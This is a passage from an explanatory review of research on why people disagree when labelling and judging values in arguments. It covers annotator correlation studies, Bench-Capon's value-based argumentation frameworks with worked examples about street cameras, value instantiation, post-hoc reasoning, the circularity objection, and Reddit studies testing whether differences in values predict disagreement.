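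To compare two people's answers, the team ranked the 19 values by each person's ratings of the post and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They used the same method to compare individuals with various predictors.

| What the team compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of everyone else (the consensus) | 0.260 |
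| GPT-4o fine-tuned on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model personalised for the individual | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn against reading these figures as absolute levels of agreement. Most ratings are 0, so a small change to one rating can move many values up or down the ranking. Suppose Alice gives humility a 1 and everything else a 0, while Bob gives tolerance a 1 and everything else a 0. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is about −0.05. If both give every value a 0, the correlation is undefined, so the analysis leaves out a case of perfect agreement. The figures are better for comparing predictors.

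The questionnaire may also have turned one disagreement into several. To save time, it first asked about broad groups of values, then asked about the specific values in a group only if the annotator had seen that group in the post. Someone who saw no concern for others in the solar-storm post would automatically give 0 to every value in that group.

The personalised model is the best evidence in the study that differences between annotators carry over from one post to another. Each person answered 25 extra questions about how strongly particular posts reflected particular values. The personalised model combined these answers with the fine-tuned model's predictions to estimate how that person would rate a new post. Random slips in the answers wouldn't improve those estimates.

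But the improvement from 0.294 to 0.334 may not be entirely due to personalisation. The final stage of the program learned from ratings of 3,000 posts, whereas the fine-tuned model had learned from 600. The final stage relied mainly on the fine-tuned model's predictions but also used the 25 personal answers, and Epstein and colleagues don't report how well it performed without them.

People who held a value strongly were more likely to see it in a post for eight of the 19 values: dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. The eight include both of Bob's values but not universalism: concern, the value that Alice saw. If the result also applies to political arguments, Bob's labels are more likely to reflect his own priorities than Alice's are to reflect hers.

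Eight is probably too many to be chance, since 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false result. If the cause were a habit of giving high numbers on every scale, which could make people seem both to hold a value and to see it everywhere, it should have affected all 19 values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. People who care about achievement may also be better at noticing it, which would make their labels more accurate than other people's, not more biased. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

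### Looking for a few simple patterns

Before the main study, 51 people each rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values, a total of 570 items per person. Epstein and colleagues subtracted the average rating for each item, leaving only the differences between people. They then used principal component analysis to look for sets of items on which people tend to depart from the average together. If disagreement were mainly political, for instance, conservatives might rate certain items higher and liberals lower, and one component could then account for much of the variation.

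The team needed 25 components, half the maximum possible for 51 people, to cover 86% of the variation among the annotators. This counts against any simple explanation, such as people differing mainly in their politics or in how readily they see values of any kind. Schwartz's theory arranges values along two broad dimensions, which would also be far too few to describe these differences.

The 25 components don't show that people read posts in 25 distinct ways, because random mistakes also spread variation over many components. By a rough calculation, the largest 25 of 50 components would cover about 63% of the variation if the ratings were pure noise and every item varied equally. The actual figure is higher, which suggests some shared patterns, but it would also be higher if some items varied more than others. The published total doesn't show how much the first few components cover. Because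 everyone rated each item only once, the analysis can't separate someone's lasting way of reading from a passing lapse of attention.

### Patterns in one person's labels

Researchers can look for an annotator's habits directly when that person has labelled thousands of texts. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) studied the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, in which 23 trained annotators labelled 35,108 tweets. For each of the five moral foundations, an annotator could mark a tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither. At least three annotators labelled each tweet, and each annotator labelled about 5,000 tweets on average.

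The team compared three programs based on BERT. The simplest gave the same prediction for every annotator. Another added three numbers for how readily each annotator chose virtue, vice or neither. The most complex learned how each annotator responded to different features of the text.

| Foundation | F1, same for everyone | F1, with each annotator's general tendencies | F1, with each annotator's responses to the text |
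|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.728 |

The improvement from 0.626 to 0.668 could arise because some annotators mark almost everything as moral and others are more cautious, even if they all understand particular tweets the same way. Ren and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the learned numbers with counts of how often each person used each label, which worked about as well.

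The further rise to 0.728 depends on the text, so annotators must differ consistently in which tweets they label, as well as in how many. Even their general tendencies varied by foundation. Two annotators both marked harm unusually often and care unusually seldom, but when labelling fairness, one often chose neither and the other tended to see the virtue, so their differences can't be described by calling one strict and the other lenient.

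Ren and colleagues measured how well a program predicts one person's labels. Finding a dispute is harder because it requires correct predictions for several people at once, so a model that is good enough for the first task can still fail at the second. Their results therefore need not contradict Homayounirad and colleagues' failure to infer disagreement from models of individuals.

A pattern that a program can learn may still be an error. An annotator who had misunderstood the definition of purity would misapply it consistently, and the program would learn that too. Groups of annotators also labelled largely different tweets, so some of what looks like personal style may reflect the group's topics. The corpus's creators collected information about the annotators' politics and own moral foundations, but Ren and colleagues didn't have access to it, so they couldn't test whether people who care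 more about purity are more likely to see it.

Researchers who know which groups annotators belong to can look for patterns that several people share. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that, like MACE, estimates how reliable each annotator is, but allows each group to have its own correct answer. The method can then keep a reading that is common within one group even if most annotators reject it, while still discounting careless workers. It needs no written reasons, so researchers can apply it to existing datasets. But if Alice is the only person in her group who sees universalism, her answer will still look like a mistake. Xu and Jurgens also caution that group membership often predicts an individual's labels poorly.

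### How to find out about Alice and Bob

If Bob labelled the multi-party argument again after a few weeks and no longer ticked achievement, his first answer would probably have been a slip or a guess. If he ticked it again, he would need to explain why, and the other annotators would need to judge whether his reason made sense. If they accepted it, his reading would be legitimate, but they still wouldn't know where it came from. To find out whether he sees achievement in the argument because he values it, researchers would need his answers to a values questionnaire, his labels for many other arguments, and the same data from many other people.

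None of these studies combined all of these steps for value labels. Epstein and colleagues came closest, with questionnaires, 30 posts per person and some written reasons. Homayounirad and colleagues had repeated disagreements between the same four people, but didn't have their reasons or know what they valued. Neither team had annotators label the same item twice, so neither could measure how much of the disagreement was noise.

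Repeating part of the Touché study would be fairly cheap. At the original speed and rate of pay, three annotators could relabel 500 arguments in about 67 hours for roughly $540, plus the cost of writing and checking reasons. A program like Homayounirad and colleagues' direct model could pick out arguments that seem likely to divide people. The sample should also include some randomly chosen arguments, because inconsistency on the most disputed texts would be a poor guide to inconsistency on the rest.

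## Can the same labels explain opposite verdicts?

Even if annotators agreed on every value label and all the labels were correct, people could still reach opposite verdicts on an argument, because the labels don't record how much each value matters to anyone. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), gives the example of taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would work as promised and that both equality and enterprise are good, so they disagree only about which matters more.

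Bench-Capon turned this idea into a formal model, the value-based argumentation framework. It extends an earlier model by Phan Minh Dung, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which attack which. In Dung's model, someone can reasonably accept an argument if the arguments they accept defeat everything that attacks it. Every attack counts, so if two arguments attack each other, a person can consistently accept either one, and the model gives no reason to choose between them.

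Bench-Capon added a value for each argument and a set of audiences. An audience is one person or many people who rank the values in the same way. He also added a rule for when an attack succeeds:

argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's

An attack therefore fails only when the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack to the value of the attacking argument. The attack succeeds if the two values are the same or the audience has no preference between them.

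### Two arguments about street cameras

Suppose a city is deciding whether to install cameras in its streets, and residents hear two arguments:

- **Security:** The city should install cameras, because they help the police to catch muggers.
- **Privacy:** The city should not install cameras, because they record where innocent people go and whom they meet.

Kiesel and colleagues' list includes a suitable label for each argument, "have a safe country" for one and "have privacy" for the other. The arguments attack each other because the city can't both install the cameras and not install them. Erin ranks security above privacy, Frank ranks privacy above security, and Grace has no preference.

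| | Erin | Frank | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the privacy argument defeat the security argument? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the security argument defeat the privacy argument? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which argument can this person accept? | Security | Privacy | Either, but not both |

The privacy and security arguments attack each other. Erin ranks security higher, so for her the attack on the security argument fails and the attack on the privacy argument succeeds. She accepts the security argument and supports the cameras. For Frank the results are reversed, and he opposes the cameras. Erin and Frank have heard the same arguments with the same labels, so only their rankings can explain their opposite verdicts.

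Erin can support the cameras without denying that they invade people's privacy. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote the philosopher John Searle's view that even perfectly rational and fully informed people would sometimes disagree, because they have different values and interests. They also point out that the US Supreme Court decides almost a fifth of its cases by five votes to four. These votes show that experts often disagree about the same case, but they don't show that the experts' values are the reason.

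Opposite rankings can also lead to the same verdict. Bench-Capon discusses a diabetic man, Hal, who loses his insulin in an accident and saves his life by taking some from the house of another diabetic, Carla, while she is out. There are four arguments:

1. Hal was justified, because he was saving his life (life).
2. Hal was not justified, because he infringed Carla's property rights (property). This attacks argument 1.
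3. If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property). This attacks argument 2.
4. Hal need not compensate her, because nobody should die for being too poor to pay (life). This attacks argument 3.

For people who rank life above property, argument 4 defeats argument 3. Argument 2 then survives, but it can't defeat argument 1, because this group puts life first. For people who rank property above life, argument 4 fails, so argument 3 survives and defeats argument 2. Both groups conclude that Hal was justified, though only the second insists that he pay. A researcher who knew only that someone thought Hal was justified couldn't tell which value that person put first.

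The framework also gives each argument exactly one value, while the arguments in the Touché data often have several. Suppose the security argument about cameras is also labelled "have a comfortable life", because people could walk home at night without worrying. Someone might rank a safe country first, privacy second and a comfortable life third. For them, the security argument has one value above privacy and one below it, and Bench-Capon's rule doesn't determine which of the two counts. The Touché labels don't mark which of an argument's values is most important either.

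### The same value, applied differently

Frank could also oppose the cameras on security grounds, by arguing that a stalker with a friend in the control room could use them to follow someone home. Both sides would then be appealing to security, and nobody can rank a value above itself. Each argument would therefore defeat the other for every audience, which puts everyone in Grace's position. Value rankings can't explain why Erin worries more about muggers and Frank more about stalkers.

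Psychologists call a concrete application of a value an instantiation. Gregory Maio distinguishes three levels at which people think about values: the whole system of values, single abstract values such as equality, and instantiations such as paying men and women the same wage. Two people can agree at the first two levels and differ at the third. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites research which found that people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans but supported gender equality less. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey they tended to support it slightly less.

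Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. When asked about protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. When asked about creativity, 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians.

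Only these two examples differed between countries by more than 50 percentage points, and the Indian results may be unreliable. The Indian participants answered in English, often with a single word, and the team left India out of its next study because the answers were poor. People from the same country also gave very different examples. Hanel and colleagues suggest this is because people seldom think about or discuss their values, so they don't develop a shared understanding of what those values involve.

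In the second study, 677 Brazilian and British students saw examples of values and chose the best match for each from six possible values. For 86 of 137 examples, both groups clearly favoured the value that the researchers expected. The groups differed by more than 50 points on only five examples:

| Example | Most Brazilians chose | Most British participants chose |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling | Pleasure (84%) | Freedom (75%) |
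| Living your own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline (84%) | Freedom (83%) |
| Keeping a good balance between work and life | Success (73%) | A varied life (79%) |
| Customer service | Social justice (61%) | Helpfulness (83%) |
| Being able to buy organic food | No clear majority reported | Wealth (61%) |

The second example is striking because self-discipline and freedom belong to values that Schwartz's theory predicts will conflict. But the students mostly recognised each other's examples. Nationality seems to explain little about how people apply values, and differences between individuals may matter more. The researchers didn't ask for verdicts, so the studies can't show how often such differences make people disagree about a policy.

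However, thinking of a particular example can influence what people do. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which some participants thought about discrimination based on gender and others about discrimination against left-handed people. Participants considered both equally unfair, but thinking about gender had a stronger effect on whether they later discriminated against others. Someone may sincerely value equality but not think of it in a less familiar case.

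### The same value, different facts

People may also agree on what a value requires but disagree about what a policy would do. Ponizovskiy and colleagues use the term "value-instantiating belief" for a belief that an action would promote or harm a value. For example, a person who cares about nature has reason to favour electric cars if they think the cars are cleaner than the alternatives, and to oppose them if they think the cars are dirtier. Caring more about nature would then make the two sides disagree more strongly.

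In *On Sanders, Trump, and rhinoceroses*, Ponizovskiy (2022) surveyed 2,038 people about four political acts, including voting for Donald Trump. Liberals thought that voting for Trump would harm universalist values, while conservatives emphasised benefits for self-direction and security. These beliefs and people's values together predicted their attitudes better than values alone. This improvement is hard to interpret, because someone who already dislikes a politician may expect bad consequences for that reason.

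Bench-Capon treats "fact" as a value that every audience must rank first. He argues that people may choose between life and property, but that ignoring a fact because of one's values is wishful thinking. Suppose a reliable study shows that street cameras don't help the police catch muggers. This factual argument defeats the security argument, even for Erin. Nothing then defeats the privacy argument, so Erin and Frank agree that the city shouldn't install the cameras.

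If another study finds that cameras do help, the two factual arguments defeat each other, and Erin can consistently believe either study. If she believes the new one and Heidi, who also ranks security above privacy, believes the earlier one, Erin will support the cameras and Heidi will oppose them, even though the labels and their rankings are the same. Frank opposes the cameras whichever study is right. A survey of values would therefore put Erin and Heidi on the same side, although Heidi would vote with Frank.

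Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect factual disputes to be easier to resolve in principle, because beliefs have to match the one actual world, while people can reasonably want different futures. But the evidence on a policy may remain unclear for years. People may also have heard different arguments. Bench-Capon assumes that everyone in a dispute knows the same arguments and agrees on which ones attack which, but Erin may never have thought about stalkers in the control room.

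### Reasons that come after the verdict

Erin may say she supports the cameras for security reasons when she actually supports them because she likes the mayor who proposed them. The label "security" would be correct for her argument but wouldn't explain her verdict. Touché's annotators labelled plausible justifications for each argument, which may not be what convinced the speaker.

Jonathan Haidt, who later helped develop moral foundations theory, argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In an earlier study, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy asked students about a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many students said this was wrong because of the risk of inbreeding or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, students often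 kept their verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it.

People can even defend a view they don't hold. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people in Sweden how much they agreed with a set of moral statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of some statements on the completed form, including one about whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. Most participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said.

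Critics question how much these experiments show. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman repeated the sibling study in 2015 and found that many people didn't believe the siblings would really come to no harm, so they had a reason for their verdict, though it contradicted the story. Reasoning can also change verdicts. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of the siblings. When people had to think about the argument for two minutes, those given the strong one judged the siblings less harshly than those given the weak one.

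The experiments with unusual stories and secretly altered forms show that people can invent reasons, but not how often they do so in ordinary policy debates. A quick intuition may also come from a value. If a friend's mugging left Erin concerned about safety, that concern could lead her to approve of the cameras at once, even if she only put it into words later. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt that people cite the values behind their verdicts than to doubt that their values shape those verdicts.

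### The circularity objection

The researchers explain Erin's support for the cameras by saying that she ranks security above privacy, but they inferred that ranking from her support. If she had opposed the cameras, they would have inferred the opposite ranking and called that the explanation, so with only these two arguments, no verdict could count against the researchers.

Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, prove a general version of this. They start from a record of which attacks a person accepts and ask whether some combination of attacks, value labels and rankings could have produced it. If researchers can choose all three freely, some combination always fits a single person's record. They can list only the attacks that the person accepts and rank all the values equally.

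The objection becomes weaker if the researchers fix the arguments and labels in advance and ask for more verdicts. Suppose Erin judges three disputes: security against privacy, privacy against convenience, and convenience against security. Of the 2³ = 8 possible sets of verdicts, six fit a ranking of the three values. The other two are circular, such as favouring security over privacy, privacy over convenience, and convenience over security. If Erin answered at random, a ranking would still fit her verdicts 75% of the time. With ten values and one dispute for each of the 45 pairs, a ranking would fit only about one random set of verdicts in ten million (10! ÷ 2⁴⁵).

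Explaining several people's views with the same labels is also harder. Airiau and colleagues give an example of two people whose views no shared labels can explain, even if each person ranks the values differently. One accepts three attacks that form a circle (A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A), and the other rejects all three. To reject them, the second person would have to rank B's value above A's, C's above B's and A's above C's, which is impossible.

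*From Contexts to Values* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) measured how rarely a single set of value labels would fit by chance. The paper is about circumstances rather than people. For instance, an argument about safety may defeat one about cost during an emergency but not during routine planning. The mathematics is the same if each set of circumstances stands for a person with their own ranking of the values. Sadowski and Chudziak generated random attacks between arguments and random outcomes, then checked whether any single set of labels, with a separate ranking for each person, could reproduce them.

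| | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three arguments | 54.9% | 10.5% | 1.51% |
| Four arguments | 20.3% | 0.52% | 0.009% |
| Five arguments | 4.1% | 0.003% | Less than 0.002% |

Even one person's outcomes often don't fit any ranking of values, because the list of attacks is fixed here. The claim that values can accommodate any disagreement is therefore too strong. But Sadowski and Chudziak warn that random outcomes don't model real debates. People's verdicts follow patterns, and a ranking might fit a pattern that has another cause, such as loyalty to a party.

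Researchers can also make a ranking fit a person's verdicts by changing the labels. Suppose Erin supports street cameras but opposes letting the police read private messages. If both disputes are between security and privacy, no single ranking explains her verdicts. A researcher could decide that the messages involve a different value, such as intimacy, and say that Erin ranks intimacy first, security second and privacy third. This may be true, but Airiau and colleagues show that extra values make it easier to fit a person's views, and easiest if every argument has its own value. With 54 values to choose from, a researcher who already knows the verdicts has many ways to relabel the arguments to fit them.

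### Four tests of an explanation

To answer the circularity objection, researchers first need to measure people's values independently of the verdicts they want to explain. They could give Erin and Frank one of Schwartz's questionnaires before mentioning cameras. If Erin answered it afterwards, she might say she cares about security because she had just argued for it. The questions also have to be general, since asking whether the state should watch over its citizens would be close to asking about the cameras.

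The values should then predict verdicts on new items. Researchers could use Erin's answers and the value labels to predict what she will think of identity cards or police access to phone records, without changing the labels once they know her verdicts. One correct prediction proves little, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Some of the items also need to divide people, because if nearly everyone objects to a proposal, a program can predict Erin's objection without knowing anything about her.

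Values also have to improve on simpler predictions from demographics and past verdicts. If older people care more about security and are more likely to support cameras, Erin's age might predict her verdict as well as her values do. Her past verdicts might do even better, since someone who has supported every previous surveillance measure will probably support the next one. Improving on her past verdicts is hard because they may already reflect her values, so her values could matter even if measuring them adds nothing to the prediction.

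Finally, verdicts should change when researchers change how much the proposal affects a value. They could tell some residents that the cameras will blur every face unless a court orders otherwise. If concern for privacy explains Frank's opposition, this should soften his view more than the views of people who care little about privacy. If everyone became equally more favourable, the experiment wouldn't show that their different values had caused the disagreement.

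Ponizovskiy and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 1,724 people, mostly Americans. Participants completed a 57-question survey of their values, then read three scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a version in which an action would promote a value, one in which it would harm that value, or a neutral one.

In the first scenario, an employer was considering an immigrant for a computing job. The applicant had either faced discrimination in the job market or been accused of sexual harassment. The second scenario was about sharing a ride with a stranger. Reviews either called the driver extremely careful or said he seemed to have been partying and kept stopping for energy drinks. In the third, the teacher of a training course either expected students to memorise the material or asked them challenging questions and was willing to discuss controversial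 topics.

The table shows how much more favourably participants rated the action, on a seven-point scale, for each additional point they scored on the value.

| Scenario | Value | Action promotes the value | Neutral version | Action harms the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the applicant | Universalism: concern | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.32 |
| Sharing the ride | Security: personal | +0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
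| Taking the course | Conformity: rules | +0.16 | +0.16 | −0.08 |

In all three scenarios, the same value predicted a more favourable attitude in one version and a less favourable one in another. Researchers who ignored which version participants had read could easily miss the influence of values. For example, the average of +0.46 and −0.32 is only +0.07, which would make concern for others look almost unrelated to the hiring decision. The neutral ride scenario gave nearly the same result as the dangerous one, probably because people already thought that sharing a ride with a stranger was risky.

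The interaction between people's values and the version they read accounted for only about 5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in attitudes to the applicant, 2% for the ride and 1% for the course. The scenarios also changed more than one thing. An accusation of sexual harassment raises questions about safety and trust as well as justice, so people who score highly on universalism may have reacted to something other than justice.

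The experiment measured values before verdicts and changed the value at stake. It didn't test whether a person's values could predict their verdicts on new scenarios, or whether they did so better than demographics and past ratings.

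## Do people with different values disagree more often?

If value priorities cause disagreement, people with different priorities should disagree more often than people with similar ones. In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023), van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues tested this on the discussion site Reddit. They inferred the values of about 19,000 users from 11.4 million comments, then checked whether users who disagreed had less similar values than users who agreed. Most of their tests favoured the hypothesis that there was no difference.

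### From comments to value profiles

The verdicts came from an existing dataset, DEBAGREEMENT. It has 42,894 pairs of comments and replies, according to *STEntConv* (2024), a later study that used it. The pairs come from forums about Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter, the Democrats and the Republicans. At least three crowdworkers had judged whether each reply agreed with the comment, disagreed with it or was neutral. Van der Meer and colleagues downloaded up to 1,000 recent comments by each user who was still active, and removed comments from forums about subjects such as gaming.

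They trained BERT on two datasets to find values in the comments. One was Kiesel and colleagues' arguments, with the 20 categories merged back into Schwartz's original ten values. The other was ValueNet, which Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had built to make chatbots more sensitive to people's values. It contains 21,374 short descriptions of everyday behaviour. Four crowdworkers labelled each description "yes" if the behaviour would appeal to someone who holds a given value, "no" if it would put them off, or "unrelated". Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48. Qiu and colleagues kept only descriptions on which at least three workers agreed, so ValueNet also leaves out the cases that divided people most.

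Van der Meer and colleagues counted both "yes" and "no" as a sign that the value was present. Visiting a sick friend and refusing to visit one would therefore both count as benevolence.

The trained model had an F1 of 0.81 on Kiesel and colleagues' arguments and 0.63 on ValueNet. These scores seem to average how well the model marks values as present and as absent, so they aren't comparable with the lower ValueEval scores, which count only the values marked as present. The team didn't test the model on Reddit comments.

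They then counted how many of each user's comments mentioned each value and divided each count by the user's total value mentions. This gave every user a value profile made of ten shares, one for each value. The method assumes that the more often people mention a value, the more important it is to them. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses written descriptions instead of shares.

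### Comparing two profiles

One of the team's four measures of similarity was Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the values in two profiles. Suppose Erin and Frank mention only four values:

| | Security | Universalism | Achievement | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Frank | 25% | 45% | 10% | 20% |

Four values make six pairs. Erin and Frank order two of these differently: security and universalism, and achievement and tradition. The formula is:

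tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs in a different order ÷ all pairs)

For Erin and Frank, tau is 1 − 2 × (2 ÷ 6) = 0.33. A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The other three measures compare the shares themselves, and one of them treats neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle as partly alike.

To decide whether disagreeing users were less similar, the team calculated a Bayes factor for each test:

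Bayes factor = probability of the data if disagreeing users are less similar on average ÷ probability of the data if there is no difference

If someone starts out thinking that a real difference is as likely as no difference, a Bayes factor of 3 should raise their estimate of the chance of a real difference to 75%, and a Bayes factor of 1/3 should lower it to 25%. The team treated Bayes factors above 3 as evidence for a link between values and disagreement, those below 1/3 as evidence against it, and those in between as inconclusive.

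### One hundred tests

With five forums, four measures of similarity and five settings for how many value mentions a user needed to be included, there were 100 tests. Most gave evidence against a link. The lowest Bayes factor was 0.079, in the Brexit forum, which means that the data were about 13 times more probable if there was no difference. Only six tests gave a Bayes factor above 3:

| Forum | Measure of similarity | Minimum value mentions | Bayes factor |
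|---|---|---|---|
| Black Lives Matter | Cosine | 10 | 17.5 |
| Black Lives Matter | Cosine, adjusted for the circle | 10 | 12.5 |
| Black Lives Matter | Kendall's tau | 250 | 10.5 |
| Black Lives Matter | Manhattan distance | 10 | 4.2 |
| Brexit | Cosine, adjusted for the circle | 500 | 3.4 |
| Black Lives Matter | Cosine, adjusted for the circle | 50 | 3.2 |

Van der Meer and colleagues doubt the Brexit result because that forum had the fewest users, and few of them had 500 value mentions. They suggest the link appeared in the Black Lives Matter forum because its users had the most diverse values. By their own figures, though, those users seem to have had the most similar values. The average tau between users was highest in that forum, at 0.343, and a higher tau means more similar profiles under their formula.

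The five Black Lives Matter results also come from overlapping sets of users, so they aren't independent confirmations. The other 15 tests in that forum did not pass the threshold. With a minimum of ten mentions, three measures indicated a link but Kendall's tau did not. With a minimum of 250, only Kendall's tau did. If values and disagreement were unrelated, a single test would have at most a 6% chance of producing a Bayes factor as high as 17.5. The true chance is probably well below that limit, but the team ran 100 tests, so a few high results are weak evidence.

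A Bayes factor also doesn't measure how large a difference is. In a big enough sample, even a tiny difference can produce a high Bayes factor, and the team didn't report how much less similar the disagreeing users were.

Other researchers have made the findings sound more positive than they were. Epstein and colleagues write that the study found an association between dissimilar values and disagreement, but don't mention that most of the tests found none.

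### Using a questionnaire instead

The team also measured values directly, by giving 26 people a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then asked these people whether they agreed with 25 of the Reddit comments. Three comments were dropped because most people felt neutral about them or couldn't judge them, which left 572 judgments. The team compared each person's values with those of the comment's author, which still came from the classifier. For each comment, they tested whether the people who disagreed had values less similar to the author's than the people who agreed.

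Most of these tests were inconclusive. Two gave Bayes factors above 3 (6.5 and 3.1), both for comments from the Democrats forum that called on people to act, for instance by voting.

The questionnaire results are too weak to show that the classifier missed a link. Each test divided only 26 people into two groups, and with so few people a Bayes factor tends to stay near 1 whether or not there is a link. The questionnaire was also unreliable. Researchers usually want a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions about the same value, of at least 0.7. Only conformity reached that, at 0.72, and tradition scored 0.05.

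In a last experiment, the team tested whether value profiles help a program predict if a reply agrees with a comment. BERT had an F1 of 0.62 with the text alone and 0.64 with both users' profiles added. Replacing the profiles with random numbers left the score at 0.62, so the profiles probably contained a little useful information. But adding them lowered a simpler program's score. Without the text, value profiles scored 0.31, the same as basic facts about users' accounts, such as their age and number of posts. A summary of the words each user typically wrote scored 0.41.

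### Why the link was so weak

Van der Meer and colleagues read some of the exchanges that didn't fit their hypothesis and found five likely reasons. Some users had mentioned too few values for a meaningful profile. Some exchanges involved no values, such as a factual answer to a question. Some people argued about whether a decision was good without saying what they meant by "good". A reply may object to only one point in a comment, while a profile describes the whole person. Finally, a few agreement labels were wrong, for instance because crowdworkers had missed sarcasm.

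Only the second reason suggests that values are unimportant in some disputes. The others are mostly measurement problems, which could hide a real link.

A more basic problem is that people can mention a value often without ranking it highly. An atheist who argues against religion every day will mention tradition constantly, so the method would give them much the same profile as a devout believer. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues criticise the study for this in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024). They trained a second classifier to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a value, and applied both to millions of Reddit posts. Posts on the atheism forum did mention tradition often, but were negative about it overall.

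What people mention also depends on the subject. Someone who posts mainly about crime will seem to care about security, and someone who never has reason to mention their family may seem not to care about benevolence. *Value Faces* (2026), which used language models to infer people's values from conversations, ran into the same difficulty. In a pilot, the models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up. They stopped doing this once they had an option for values that were not discussed.

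The classifier probably made many mistakes too. Stimulation was one of the two most common values in all five forums, although excitement and novelty hardly seem central to arguments about Brexit. ValueEval teams also found it one of the hardest values to detect. Borenstein and colleagues tested a similar classifier on Reddit by having three people rank sets of three posts by how closely they related to a value. The classifier's rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with the people's average ranking. That is modest for sets that should have been easy to rank, since each contained one post that the classifier had scored high for the value, one it had scored in the middle and one it had scored low.

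Even accurate labels might not reveal what people value. When Borenstein and colleagues compared values in the Reddit forums of 32 countries with questionnaire results from the same countries, the average correlation was −0.03. They found a stronger link within the United States, where tradition came up more in the forums of more conservative states (a correlation of 0.55). Nobody has shown that the profiles of individual users are accurate, though the comparison between countries doesn't prove them wrong, because Reddit users aren't typical of their countries.

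### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the original test with better profiles, but several later studies come close. Borenstein and colleagues compared forums with opposing views. A feminist forum and a men's rights forum both often mentioned universalism, benevolence and self-direction, and both strongly opposed conformity, so opponents can appeal to much the same values. Forums for vegans and for people who eat only meat differed more, mainly because the vegans were much more hostile to conformity.

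The closest later work is *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), a study of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh avoided several of the earlier problems. They registered their main analyses in advance. They had a language model record whether each comment supported a value, opposed it or didn't mention it, and compared two people only on values that both had mentioned.

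The researchers first estimated the values that 704 commenters usually expressed in other discussions and compared them with the values in the posts they replied to. Commenters whose usual values were further from the poster's were slightly less likely to earn a delta. A one-standard-deviation increase in this distance lowered the odds by about 8%.

In a separate sample, the distance between the values in the post and those in the commenter's first reply made no clear difference to the odds of a delta. When Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used the whole conversation instead, a one-standard-deviation increase in distance was associated with about 32% lower odds. They suggest that successful commenters gradually emphasise values that matter to the poster. But posters who have been won over may also start to repeat the commenter's values, in which case the similarity would result from the persuasion.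 A similar convergence occurred between language models in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where the values that models cited became 30–60% more similar in debates that ended in agreement.

The study measured persuasion, not disagreement. Commenters on ChangeMyView are there to argue against the post, so the results can't show whether people with different values are more likely to disagree.

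*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) studied endorsement rather than disagreement, using tweets about COVID-19 from spring 2020. Fu and Rizoiu scored users' tweets for the five moral foundations, then compared pairs in which one user had retweeted the other more than five times with pairs in which neither endorsed the other. The retweeting pairs had more similar moral profiles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.934 compared with 0.892. This is clearer evidence of a link than the Reddit study found, but the difference is small. If the profiles included retweeted posts, some of the similarity would come from the same tweets being counted in both users' profiles.

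The moral profiles added little to predictions of who would retweet whom. Fu and Rizoiu's program ranked a real pair above a false one 92% of the time with all the information and 90% of the time without the moral profiles. A program given only the moral profile of the person being retweeted still scored 84%. That profile alone can't show whether the two users' values match, so the program must have learned which kinds of authors people tend to retweet.

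### Predicting one person's verdicts

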